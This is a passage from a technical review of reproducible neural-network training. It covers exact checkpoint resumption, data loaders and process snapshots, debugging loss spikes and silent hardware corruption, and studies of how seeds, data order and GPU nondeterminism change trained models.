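Each GPU has its own random generator. If a program saves only the first GPU's generator state and loads it on every GPU, all the GPUs draw the same dropout pattern. If it resets the generators with the original seed, the run repeats the draws from its first steps. Neither mistake raises an error, and the loss curve may look normal. Ahmed and Abbas reduced the amount of random state by computing each image's augmentation from the seed, the epoch and the image's row number, so an image gets the same augmentation in a given epoch even if the run has been resumed.

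A data loader reads ahead of the network, so some samples may be in flight (read but not yet used for training) when a checkpoint is saved. If the loader has read 1,000 samples and the network has trained on 900, resuming from position 1,000 skips 100 samples. Resuming from position 900 is correct only if the loader can recreate those 100 samples exactly.

Many programs add up gradients from several small batches before they update the weights, so a checkpoint saved partway through would also have to contain the partial sum. Ahmed and Abbas avoided this by saving only between updates. They wrote each checkpoint to a temporary file and renamed it once it was complete, so a crash during saving couldn't leave a damaged file that looked valid.

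### Testing the resume

The standard test compares an interrupted run with an uninterrupted one:

1. Train for 200 steps, then do the same again in a new process, and check that the two runs match. If they don't, the fault isn't in the checkpoint.
2. Start a third run with the same settings and stop it after it has saved a checkpoint at step 100.
3. Resume from that checkpoint in a new process and continue to step 200.
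4. Compare every bit of the final weights, the optimizer state and everything else in the table.

The first half of the test should come from a run set to the full 200 steps and stopped at step 100. Many learning-rate schedules depend on the total length, so setting it to 100 would make the rate fall too early, and the test would fail even with a perfect checkpoint. Step 100 should also lie in the middle of an epoch, because a program that doesn't restore its position in the data may still pass if it resumes at the start of one. Two hundred steps can be too few for the loss scaler to change its factor, so it's worth forcing an overflow before step 100.

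As with two full runs, the first difference shows where to look. If the state already differs just after loading, the program saved or loaded something incorrectly. If batch 101 differs, the fault is in the data position or the samples in flight. If the gradients match but the updated weights don't, the optimizer, schedule or loss scaler is the likely cause.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, ran a similar check before an experiment on a small transformer. Three checkpoints, from early, middle and late in training, were each continued twice with the same seed. The two continuations had to match bit for bit in their weights, optimizer state and raw outputs. Truong also checked that the running network shared no memory with the saved state. If they share memory, training overwrites the checkpoint, and the second continuation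 starts from the wrong place.

Passing a test that compares interrupted and uninterrupted runs verifies resumption only for the configuration tested. Dadras and Yurtsever (2026), in *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning*, include such a test in the development checks for their research software, but they don't claim bit-identical results across platforms or execution modes.

### Resuming on a different number of GPUs

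A run may resume on fewer GPUs because some have failed, or on more because others have become free. Even if the total batch size stays the same, the loader may assign the data differently, so the network receives different batches. The GPUs also group their sums differently, so the rounding changes.

*ZEPHON* (Böther, Wills and colleagues, 2026) shows how data loading can affect a resumed run. With a standard data loader, a language model with a billion parameters followed a different loss curve for each number of GPUs it resumed on.

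If the step number determines which samples belong to a batch, as in OPEN-1B, each GPU can look up its share. This often isn't possible with language model data, because the loader cuts long documents into pieces and packs short ones together to fill fixed-length sequences. The contents of step 5,000 then depend on the lengths of all the documents before it. Many teams prepare the batches in advance, but they have to repeat that work whenever they change a filter.

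Zephon, the loader that Böther and colleagues built, divides the data into a fixed number of lanes. Each lane is a separate stream with its own packing, and every training step takes the same number of samples from each lane. With four lanes, two GPUs handle two lanes each and four GPUs handle one each, so the step uses the same samples in both cases.

Each lane supplies an equal share of the batch. Zephon guarantees the same batches if the number of model copies divides the number of lanes evenly, and the number of samples that a copy processes at once divides each lane's share evenly. With a batch of 448 samples and 64 lanes, for example, each lane supplies 7 samples, so the run can switch between 8, 16, 32 and 64 copies that each process 7 samples at a time.

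Zephon recreates the samples in flight by replaying them. It reads the data in chunks, and its checkpoint lists the chunks that have entered the loader but haven't completely reached the network, along with the last sample each lane delivered. On resuming, Zephon sends the listed chunks through the loader again, discards each lane's samples up to the last one delivered, and continues with new data. The checkpoint stays small because it stores pointers to the samples, not the samples themselves. In one test it was 2.6 MiB after 100 steps and 3.0 MiB after 10,000.

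Packing makes the replay harder, because a packer's choices depend on everything it has packed before. Böther and colleagues give the example of two bins with a capacity of 10 and a stream of items of size 3. A packer that starts with both bins empty and one that starts with a bin half full settle into the same cycle but stay out of step forever. A packer that started empty after each resume could therefore produce different sequences for the rest of the run. Zephon prevents this by making the packers empty their bins and reset at fixed intervals, and by starting each replay from a reset. Even with a reset after every chunk, the share of wasted tokens rose by less than 0.37 percentage points.

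More lanes allow more choices of GPU count but make recovery slower. After a restart at step 100, the first batch took 48.5 seconds to arrive with one lane per process and 403 seconds with 64.

Böther and colleagues also trained the billion-weight model on 20 billion tokens with 8, 16, 32 and 64 GPUs. Scores on one set of benchmarks differed between GPU counts by up to 0.92 percentage points with the standard loader and by 0.06 with Zephon. The scores are averages over only two seeds, but the gap between the loaders is large.

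Zephon guarantees only the contents of each batch, not the results of the computation on it. In a shorter experiment with a model that processes images and text, Böther and colleagues used FP32 and all the deterministic GPU settings. The loss curves for different GPU counts were 5.84 times closer together with Zephon than with another loader, but they still didn't coincide. For bitwise identical results, the program also has to group its sums the same way on any number of GPUs. EasyScale, an earlier system, does this by dividing the work among a fixed number of logical workers, several of which can share one GPU.

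Current software packages therefore guarantee different things. The entry for Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's library for training language models, is based on Stoyanov and colleagues, and the others are based on Böther and colleagues.

| Software | What stays the same | Under which conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron-LM | Checkpoints, losses and accuracy | Same hardware and software |
| Mosaic Streaming | Order of the data | Any number of GPUs, if the loader can look up samples by number |
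| Grain | Order of the data | As for Mosaic Streaming; with packing, only in a fixed configuration |
| Zephon | Contents of every batch | Supported numbers of GPUs, including with packing |
| EasyScale | Every bit of the model | Different numbers of GPUs, if the loader can look up samples by number |

### Saving the whole process

CRIUgpu saves the entire running process, so the programmer doesn't have to identify every part of its state. It blocks new calls to the GPU, waits for current work to finish and copies the GPU's memory into main memory. CRIU, a Linux tool, then writes the process to disk. The snapshot includes every random number generator, counter and loader buffer, and it should also preserve an autotuner's choices.

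CRIUgpu saves a process's GPU memory by copying it directly, so it doesn't need to repeat the process's GPU calls to restore it. Earlier tools recorded and repeated those calls, and a nondeterministic call could leave the GPU in a different state from the original.

The snapshots are large. When Stoyanov and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, on one A100 GPU, the snapshot took up 9.9 GB, although the weights and AdamW's two averages need only about 1.5 GB in FP32. For an 8-billion-weight Llama model on an H100, saving the snapshot took 77 seconds and restoring it took 39.

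CRIUgpu can restore a process only on the same number and type of GPUs. At the time of the paper, it also worked only on a single machine and didn't support NCCL, the library GPUs usually use to exchange gradients. It therefore suits small jobs on shared machines better than the very large runs that crash most often. Stoyanov and colleagues evaluated speed, scaling and hardware support, so the 200-step test is still worth running after a restore.

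### Finding the cause of a loss spike

Resuming a run exactly lets engineers reproduce a problem and change one thing at a time. The problem is often a loss spike, a sudden jump in the training loss. Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-weight language model trained in 2022, had about 20 spikes. According to *COPUS* (2026), the team restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps before each spike and skipped the data that had triggered it.

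The PaLM team could test whether the data was bad, as this remedy suggests, because training was bitwise repeatable from any checkpoint. The framework was deterministic, and the contents of each batch depended only on the step number. The team trained on the batches from around a spike, starting from a different, earlier checkpoint, and no spike appeared. They concluded that a spike occurs only when a particular batch is combined with a particular state of the weights.

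Later work supports this. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) describes training a small language model while skipping every batch with an unusually high loss and restoring the optimizer's previous state. This only postponed the spikes, which suggests that the instability lay in the weights and optimizer state. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) attributes spikes to interactions between data and optimizer state. The software used to train its Ling models skips the affected update and puts the same data back into later batches at random.

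Loss spikes are harder to interpret when a run can't be resumed exactly. In the largest K2-Horizon run, the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18 near step 199,555, and the software resumed from step 199,500. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked within the next few steps. Engineers then went back to step 196,000, and the run passed the same point without a spike.

The resumes can't have been exact, because otherwise all six attempts would have behaved identically. Going back further probably helped because that resume wasn't exact either. With the same data and settings, an exact replay from step 196,000 would have led to the same spike. Going back in a nondeterministic run gives training another chance to take a slightly different path. If resumes are exact, the engineer has to change something, such as the data or the learning rate, to get a different result.

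### Finding faulty hardware

Some chips occasionally return a wrong number without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Google's team estimated that it could affect training every one to two weeks during an earlier Gemini run, according to *TrainSDC* (2026). The corruption can cause a loss spike that looks just like one with another cause, but if training is deterministic, engineers can tell them apart by repeating the step.

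Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes software that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. The software repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of these repeats revealed real corruption, so it found corruption in about one step in 6,700. It finds a faulty chip within minutes, which could take many hours on earlier large runs.

*SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at ByteDance in which engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. Some spiked, at different steps, and others trained normally. The engineers suspected the hardware because a software error would more likely recur at the same step, and they found a defective GPU. But ordinary nondeterminism can also make runs differ, so such differences are weak evidence of a hardware fault.

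ByteDance's SDCHunter uses deterministic training to find defective GPUs. It splits the cluster in half, gives both halves the same batch and compares hashes of the numbers that pass between groups of layers. After finding a mismatch, it compares the suspect group with a healthy one layer by layer until it reaches the first wrong number. Zheng and colleagues report that it has resolved 40 incidents, while ordinary stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. In their measurements, deterministic training changed the time per step by no more than 0.01%, far less than the slowdowns that others have reported.

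*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a way to find a faulty machine in two rounds of tests, provided that only one machine is faulty. Its example uses 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23. In the first round, machines with consecutive numbers form groups of four, and each group runs a smaller version of the job. Suppose the fault appears in the group with machines 12 to 15. The second round groups machines by the remainder when their number is divided by 6. If the fault now appears in the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty machine must be 13, the only one in both groups. Only 1.23% of failures required this procedure, because simpler checks and restarts resolved most of the others.

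One clean replay doesn't prove that a GPU is healthy. Among the defective GPUs that Zheng and colleagues studied, some gave a wrong result in every replay, while others did so in only one replay out of 100 million.

Corruption can also enter a checkpoint, and an exact resume then reproduces it. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) has GPUs with equivalent roles repeat the same computation alongside the live job, and treats any GPU whose result differs from the majority as faulty. It accepts a checkpoint only after these comparisons have found no corruption. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) describes an attempt to catch the damage earlier by recomputing the latest step as soon as an update looks harmful. This worked well on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights.

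### Branching from one saved state

Researchers can also use a checkpoint to measure the effect of changing a setting midway through training. They start two branches from the same state, with the same batches and random draws, and change the setting in one of them. Any difference between the branches then comes from that change.

Truong did this with a small transformer learning to add numbers modulo 97. One branch continued normally, while the other had three times the usual weight decay for 200 steps. Weight decay steadily pulls the weights towards zero. Truong compared the branches' test losses 500 steps after the split.

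A single pair of branches shows the effect for only one sequence of batches. Truong therefore repeated the comparison three times from each checkpoint, with a new seed for each pair. The effects varied much less between repeats from the same checkpoint than between checkpoints, so most of the variation came from the state of the network rather than from which batches followed.

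## Measuring how much each source of randomness changes a trained model

To measure the effect of randomness itself, researchers hold every setting fixed, let one source of randomness vary, train many networks and measure how much the results differ. This is the reverse of branching from a checkpoint, which holds the random draws fixed and changes a setting. Four studies published between 2018 and 2022 established this approach. All four found that implementation noise alone can produce visibly different networks, but their findings differ on whether it matters as much as the seeds.

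### Freeing one source at a time

Summers and Dinneen test one source of nondeterminism at a time and hold the others fixed. Suppose a program has three sources: the initial weights, the shuffling of the data and cuDNN, with settings S₁, S₂ and S₃. To test the initial weights with 100 runs, the researchers train with the settings (1, 1, 1), (2, 1, 1) and so on up to (100, 1, 1). The standard deviation of the 100 scores is the spread that the initial weights alone cause. cuDNN has no seed, so its setting can only switch deterministic mode on or off. They test it by keeping both seeds at 1 and switching that mode off.

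A good design also includes a control group in which every source is fixed. Its runs should be identical, and if they aren't, some uncontrolled source is adding to the spread in all the other groups. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports that runs with no algorithmic randomness made identical predictions on a CPU. On a GPU, their weights diverged within 100 steps, and the final networks made different predictions on a significant share of the test examples.

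An experiment can hold a source of randomness fixed by accident. *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) reports standard deviations over three seeds for a model that processes images and text. The seed controlled the initial weights and dropout but was not passed to the generator that shuffled the data, so all three networks received the same batches in the same order. The published error bars therefore leave out variation from data order.

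The result may also depend on the values chosen for the fixed seeds. Summers and Dinneen repeated some of their experiments with other values and reached the same general conclusions, but testing every combination would have taken too much computation. In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) tested more combinations with a network that generates images. They scored it by its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which measures how much the statistics of generated images differ from those of real ones, so lower is better. They paired each of 10 seeds for the initial weights with the same 15 combinations of the other seeds. The seed with the best average score came first in only 5 of the 15 combinations, so which initial weights work best depends on the other seeds.

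Because the sources interact in this way, their effects don't simply add up. If they were independent and additive, the variances (the squares of the standard deviations) would add:

σ²(all) = σ²(1) + σ²(2) + σ²(3).

Dufour and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 0.336 from the noise that their training method adds at every step, 0.294 from the initial weights and 0.221 from the data order. Adding the variances predicts a standard deviation of 0.50 when all three vary, but the measured value was 0.44. The spread measured when only one source varies therefore overstates how much fixing that source would reduce the spread while the others still vary. In an experiment in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions*, fixing only the data order didn't reduce disagreement between networks, but fixing both the data order and the initial weights did.

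### Ways to measure the spread

Researchers use several measures because two networks can be alike in one respect and different in another.

| Measure | Definition | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of accuracy | Spread of the overall scores across runs | Networks with equal accuracy can make different errors |
| Churn | Share of test examples on which two networks give different predictions, averaged over all pairs | Ignores changes in confidence |
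| Per-class or per-group spread | Standard deviation of the score within one class or group | Small groups vary more by chance |
| Distance between weights | Length of the difference between two weight vectors, each first scaled to length 1 | Reordering neurons changes the distance but not the predictions |
| Gain from averaging | Accuracy of two networks' averaged predictions, minus the mean of their separate accuracies | Detects only differences that affect accuracy |

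Suppose two networks each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. The standard deviation of their accuracy is zero, whichever images they get wrong. If they give the same wrong answers on the same ten images, churn is zero and averaging their predictions doesn't improve accuracy. If they have no errors in common, they disagree on 20 images, so churn is 20%.

The standard deviation of accuracy also depends on the size of the test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* describes 60,000 runs of an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. The standard deviation was 0.149 percentage points on the 10,000 test images, but an estimated 0.033 points for an unlimited supply of similar images. Most of the measured spread therefore came from networks that happened to make a few more or fewer errors on those particular images. This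 noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of test images, so a test set a quarter of the size doubles it.

Churn tends towards the error rate. Suppose that, among the images that 30% of runs label as cats, 30% really are cats, and that the same holds for every other percentage and class. Then the expected churn between two runs equals their error rate. The same paper proves this result again in a simplified form. Two separately trained networks with 90% accuracy should therefore disagree on about 10% of the test images. The condition holds only approximately in practice, but because churn depends on the error rate, raw churn figures from networks with very different accuracies aren't comparable.

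Estimates of spread are more precise with more runs. For normally distributed scores, an estimated standard deviation has a typical error of about 34% with 5 runs, 23% with 10, 18% with 16 and 7% with 100. Some studies instead report the range between the best and worst runs, which grows with the number of runs. For the same kind of scores, this range averages 2.3 standard deviations with 5 runs, 3.5 with 16 and 5.0 with 100.

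### Game-playing agents

Nagarajan and colleagues used their deterministic program to train six groups of five networks on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They let no source of randomness vary in one group and a single source vary in each of the others. Training lasted 20 million time steps, and every 250,000 steps each network played 100 test games, always taking the action with the highest predicted reward. In most groups, every network played from the same set of 100 different starting positions. The test games added no new randomness, so any difference in score came from the networks.

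The table gives means and standard deviations over the five networks. The "best" columns use each network's highest score during training, which researchers in this field often report.

| Free source | Final score | Relative spread | Best score | Relative spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 146.7 ± 0 | 0% | 146.7 ± 0 | 0% |
| GPU operations | 126.5 ± 15.7 | 12% | 141.9 ± 8.8 | 6% |
| Environment | 29.0 ± 10.9 | 38% | 33.6 ± 8.7 | 26% |
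| Exploratory moves | 126.9 ± 21.4 | 17% | 148.6 ± 17.0 | 11% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 ± 47.4 | 44% | 131.2 ± 31.0 | 24% |
| Choice of training batches | 132.8 ± 8.9 | 7% | 153.4 ± 33.0 | 21% |

The GPU group shows how rounding alone can change what an agent learns. Its five networks started with the same weights, made the same exploratory moves and had nearly identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps. Eventually the accumulated rounding differences became large enough to change an action. From then on, the networks encountered different game positions, learned from different data and became increasingly different. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a cascading effect. Networks with different initial weights differ from the first step, which probably explains why their final scores varied more.

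Five runs are too few to rank most of the sources. Among the sources left free to vary, the choice of training batches had the smallest effect on final scores but the largest absolute effect on best scores, because one network once scored over 200. Nagarajan and colleagues found that the variances of the final scores differed significantly between the initial-weights and GPU groups, but only at the lenient 10% level.

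The environment group is hard to compare with the others because its game was harder. At each step, the game had a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of taking the chosen one. The group's average score was much lower, so its standard deviation is small in points but large relative to the mean.

### Image classifiers with every seed fixed

Pham and colleagues asked how much ordinary image classifiers vary when only implementation noise remains. They trained six networks, first with nothing controlled and then with every seed fixed, with 16 runs per setting. They repeated both experiments with 11 combinations of software versions. The three LeNet networks classified handwritten digits from MNIST, and the larger networks classified small pictures from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

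The table shows the largest range of accuracy for any software combination, in percentage points, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Network | Dataset | Nothing controlled | All seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | MNIST | 10.8 (2.6) | 0.1 (under 0.1) |
| LeNet4 | MNIST | 10.6 (2.6) | 0.5 (0.1) |
| LeNet5 | MNIST | 90.4 (38.7) | 1.2 (0.3) |
| ResNet38 | CIFAR-10 | 1.9 (0.5) | 2.7 (0.6) |
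| ResNet56 | CIFAR-10 | 2.1 (0.6) | 1.9 (0.5) |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 2.8 (0.8) | 2.9 (0.7) |

Fixing the seeds made no detectable difference to the spread in accuracy for the three larger networks. WideResNet's accuracy still ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. For the LeNets, most of the spread disappeared, though a statistical test confirmed a difference in variance only for LeNet5. Four of the 16 uncontrolled LeNet5 runs learned almost nothing, with final accuracies between 8.6% and 19.7%, because they started from unsuitable weights. A fixed seed that gives suitable weights prevents such failures.

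The 2.9-point range for WideResNet comes from the software combination with the largest spread. Across all 11 combinations, the average range was a little over 2 points and the smallest was 1.6. Pham and colleagues ran the final test on only 2,500 images because they used the rest of the usual test set to choose the best checkpoint. At about 79% accuracy, test-set noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 0.8 points, and the measured value was 0.7. The runs produced different networks, but these figures don't establish that some were better than others on new images.

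Accuracy on individual classes varied much more. With all seeds fixed, WideResNet's accuracy on camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%. The test set had only 21 camels, so the worst network recognised 8 of them and the best recognised 19. Camels were also the most extreme of the 100 classes. Still, that difference would matter in an application that depended on recognising camels.

Implementation noise also affected training time. With all seeds fixed, the time ResNet56 took to reach its most accurate checkpoint on the validation images ranged from 2,986 to 7,324 seconds. The spread in accuracy was similar with TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano.

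### One hundred networks per source

Pham and colleagues treated all seeded sources as one group, but Summers and Dinneen separated them and used enough runs to detect fairly small differences. For each source or combination of sources, they trained a 14-layer network 100 times on CIFAR-10, for 500 epochs each time. The network's average accuracy was about 90%.

| Free source | Standard deviation of accuracy (points) | Churn | Gain from averaging two networks (points) |
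|---|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 10.7% | 1.82 |
| Data order | 0.25 ± 0.02 | 10.6% | 1.81 |
| Augmentation | 0.23 ± 0.02 | 10.7% | 1.83 |
| cuDNN | 0.22 ± 0.01 | 10.5% | 1.76 |
| All of them | 0.26 ± 0.02 | 10.7% | 1.82 |

Every source had nearly the same effect on every measure. In one test, cuDNN's nondeterminism changed the output of a single operation by 0.003%, but it led to almost as much churn as new initial weights. A comparison of the networks' internal layers also showed only small differences between sources.

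The sources' effects also overlapped almost completely. When all the sources varied, the standard deviation was 0.26 points, compared with about 0.47 if their variances had added up. Letting more sources vary didn't increase churn either, which was already close to the network's error rate of 10%, about the level expected from separately trained networks.

Summers and Dinneen attribute this to training instability. Even changing one bit in one initial weight produced nearly the same spread, so any source that alters the weights at all should have at least that much effect.

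The same pattern appeared in a small language model trained on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. The standard deviation of its perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, was 0.20 with different initial weights, 0.19 with different random draws for dropout and similar operations, and 0.18 with both.

In some kinds of model, the sources of randomness have unequal effects. In a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers, varying the initial weights caused only 0.5% churn, while varying all the sources caused 5.5%. Linear classifiers trained with this method converge to a single best solution, so most of the effect of the initial weights disappears.

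### Classes and under-represented groups

Zhuang and colleagues compared the combined effect of all algorithmic randomness with that of all implementation noise on several kinds of GPU. They trained ten networks per setting, or five for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured the effect of algorithmic randomness by varying the seeds and using deterministic operations, and the effect of implementation noise by fixing the seeds and using the ordinary operations.

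The standard deviations of accuracy, in percentage points, were small throughout for the ResNets:

| Network and dataset | GPU | Both kinds | Algorithmic only | Implementation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | P100 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | RTX 5000 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | V100 | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | P100 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
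| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | RTX 5000 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | V100 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | V100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A small three-layer network varied more, and network design seemed to matter more than the dataset. Adding batch normalisation to this network reduced its standard deviation from 0.86 to 0.30 points. Of the three GPU models, the V100 showed the most churn from implementation noise. It also has the most cores, so Zhuang and colleagues suggest that more parallel work may increase noise, though three models are weak evidence for that.

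Scores for individual classes varied more than the overall score. For ResNet-18, the standard deviation for the most variable class was 4 times the overall figure on CIFAR-10 and 23 times on CIFAR-100. Much of this is because each class has fewer images than the full test set. Even if every error were independent, a typical class would vary about 3.2 (√10) times as much as the overall score on CIFAR-10, which has 10 equal classes, and 10 times as much on CIFAR-100, which has 100. The most variable class on CIFAR-100 would be well above that, because its standard deviation is the largest of 100 imprecise estimates.

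Zhuang and colleagues compared groups of people using CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no labels. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points with both kinds of randomness present. The false negative rate is the share of positive examples that the network labels as negative.

| Group | Accuracy | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.045 | 0.537 |
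| Men | 0.049 | 2.475 |
| Women | 0.062 | 0.527 |
| Young | 0.050 | 0.585 |
| Old | 0.151 | 0.815 |

The false negative rate for men varied 4.6 times as much as the overall rate, and accuracy for old people varied 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. Zhuang and colleagues link this larger variation to under-representation in the training data. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images were positively labeled images of men, compared with 22,880 of women.

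The rate may vary more for men because networks learn less stable rules for groups with few examples, as Zhuang and colleagues suggest, or because the small number of test images makes the measured rate noisier. If the test set has the same proportions as the training set, it contains about 170 positive images of men and 2,800 of women. If errors were independent and equally frequent in both groups, the rate for men would vary about 4 times as much as the rate for women. The measured ratio is 4.7, so the number of test images could explain most of the difference.

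In either case, the variation matters for fairness audits, because an audit of one network may not apply to the next one trained by the same program. If the standard deviation is 2.5 points, two training runs can easily differ by 3 or 4 points in their false negative rate for men, although their overall accuracy is almost identical.

### Why the results differ

Zhuang and colleagues found that implementation noise usually caused less churn than algorithmic randomness, while Summers and Dinneen found almost no difference. The gap that Zhuang and colleagues found appears mainly in their smaller experiments. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, they measured churn of 14.68% from implementation noise and 14.89% from algorithmic randomness, which are as close together as Summers and Dinneen's figures.

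The difference in churn between the studies probably doesn't come from how they grouped the sources of randomness. Zhuang and colleagues varied all the seeds at once, but Summers and Dinneen found that churn stayed at 10.7% when they varied all their sources together rather than one at a time.

Some inconsistencies in the accuracy figures arise because each standard deviation comes from only ten runs. Algorithmic randomness should have about the same effect on every GPU, yet for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 its standard deviation was 0.13, 0.19 and 0.05 points on the three GPUs. These estimates are too unstable to determine which kind of randomness matters more. Churn is much less affected because ten networks form 45 pairs, and each pair is compared on thousands of images, so the difference in churn is more likely to be real.

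The networks and how the researchers trained them seem the most likely explanation. Different initial weights make two networks different from the start, but a rounding difference has to grow during training. If training ends before it has grown fully, implementation noise will cause less churn. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* supports this explanation. It reproduces the main result of Summers and Dinneen but finds that the result depends on how long training lasts. The paper also cites earlier work in which the data order caused less churn than the initial weights when the learning rate was too low.

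Training length can't be the whole explanation. Summers and Dinneen trained for about 49,000 steps, while Zhuang and colleagues trained their CIFAR networks for about 78,000. Summers and Dinneen used a maximum learning rate of 0.4, while Zhuang and colleagues started at 0.0004. These rates may not be comparable, because Zhuang and colleagues don't name the optimizer for their CIFAR runs. In their ImageNet runs, which used a learning rate of 0.1, the gap almost vanished. That fits the explanation, but the network and dataset were also different. A direct test would train one network with both sets of settings and compare the churn.

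Later studies also give mixed results. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the final loss of a language model with 300 million weights. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. This matches the pattern Summers and Dinneen found, although each figure comes from only five runs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) also found that the two sources had similar effects on accuracy for data unlike the training data, while accuracy on familiar data hardly changed. By contrast, *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) reports more churn from batch order than from initial weights.

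The clearest exception is the image generator that Dufour and colleagues studied. They trained 24 networks with identical seeds, leaving only the nondeterminism of several GPUs working together. The standard deviation of FID was 0.047, compared with 0.438 when all the seeds varied and 0.119 when the same network generated new images. The networks' weight vectors typically differed by 5% to 6% of their length, so implementation noise had changed the networks but hardly affected their scores. This may be partly because FID describes a set of 50,000 images as a whole, so two networks can generate different individual images and still receive the same score.

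Controlling some sources of randomness can help even if others remain. Fixing only the seeds reduced the spread by 89% for the image generator and prevented the failed runs for LeNet5. Nagarajan and colleagues also concluded that partial control can help. Zhuang and colleagues, however, concluded that nondeterminism should be controlled at every level or not at all, and Coakley and Gundersen cite this conclusion in the background to their own experiments. It is reasonable for the classifiers that Summers and Dinneen trained, where removing a single source achieved almost nothing.

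To find out which case applies, a researcher can train a few networks with the same fixed seeds and ordinary GPU operations, and a few more with different seeds, then compare the churn within each group. If churn is similar in both groups, fixing the seeds alone won't make the predictions more stable. If churn is much lower with fixed seeds, the seeds are worth fixing even without deterministic kernels.

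## Judging whether a tiny change will grow into a different model

Summers and Dinneen attribute the similar effects of the sources of randomness they studied to training instability, in which a tiny change in the weights grows during training into a substantially different final network. Whether a change grows this much depends on the model, when the change happens and how long training continues. Whether the final networks count as substantially different also depends on how researchers compare them.

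### Changing one bit

Summers and Dinneen looked for the smallest change that would still produce the full spread of results. They trained their 14-layer network on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed. They then trained it again after changing one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the last bit of its FP32 value. Such a change might turn −0.0066514308 into −0.0066514313. The two networks' accuracies quickly moved apart:

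| Epoch | Higher accuracy | Lower accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.74% | 25.56% | 0.18 |
| 2 | 33.45% | 31.12% | 2.33 |
| 3 | 41.27% | 30.85% | 10.42 |

By the end of training, the gap in accuracy had almost closed, at 90.0% and 90.12%, but the networks were no longer the same. Summers and Dinneen trained 100 networks this way, moving a different weight up or down by one bit each time. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.21 points, compared with 0.26 when all the sources of nondeterminism varied. Churn was 10.6%, compared with 10.7%. Their small language model gave a similar result, with churn of 17.7% after one-bit changes and 17.4% when everything varied.

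This explains why all the sources had similar effects. Any source that alters the weights early in training should cause at least about 10.6% churn, and the network's error rate of about 10% keeps churn from going much higher.

All the sources of nondeterminism together sometimes cause noticeably more churn than one-bit changes alone. On the easier MNIST digits, one-bit changes caused 0.30% churn and all the sources together caused 0.56%. On ImageNet, the figures were nearly the same, at 20.6% and 20.7%.

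### Why one hidden layer is enough

Linear classifiers don't show this instability. When Summers and Dinneen changed one bit in a linear classifier, the weights stayed extremely close to those of the original throughout training, and no test predictions changed. With one fully connected hidden layer, the same change caused 23.4% churn, almost as much as varying everything (24.9%). With one convolutional hidden layer, it caused 6.4% churn, about half as much as varying everything.

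A toy example shows why a hidden layer can make such a difference. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and a loss of (w − 1)². The slope of the loss is 2(w − 1), and with a learning rate of 0.1, each training step subtracts 0.1 times that slope from w. If two copies start with slightly different weights, each step multiplies the difference between them by 0.8, so both converge to w = 1.

Now suppose the model has a hidden layer, so that its output is the product of two weights, a and b, and its loss is (ab − 1)². One copy starts with both weights at 10⁻¹⁰ and the other with both at −10⁻¹⁰. Near zero, each step multiplies the weights by about 1.2. Within 150 steps, the first copy is close to a = b = 1 and the second to a = b = −1. Both solutions have a loss of zero, and which one each copy reached depended on an initial difference of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ in each weight.

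A step of gradient descent multiplies a small difference by about 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate and h is the curvature of the loss in the direction of the difference. A linear classifier's loss is convex, so its curvature is never negative and differences don't grow unless the learning rate is too high. A hidden layer introduces directions with negative curvature, in which differences grow exponentially at first.

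The formula applies only while the copies are close together. *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) measured the distance between the weights of such copies and found that it did not grow exponentially over training as a whole. The size of the original change also barely affected the distance. One possible reason is that any exponential growth ends very early.

### When training is most sensitive

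Although the networks diverged within three epochs, training stays sensitive to small changes well after that. Summers and Dinneen trained networks identically for a certain number of epochs, then let one source of randomness vary until the end. When the variation began after 50 of the 500 epochs, the spread in accuracy was nearly as large as when it was present from the beginning. The spread fell only gradually as the variation began later.

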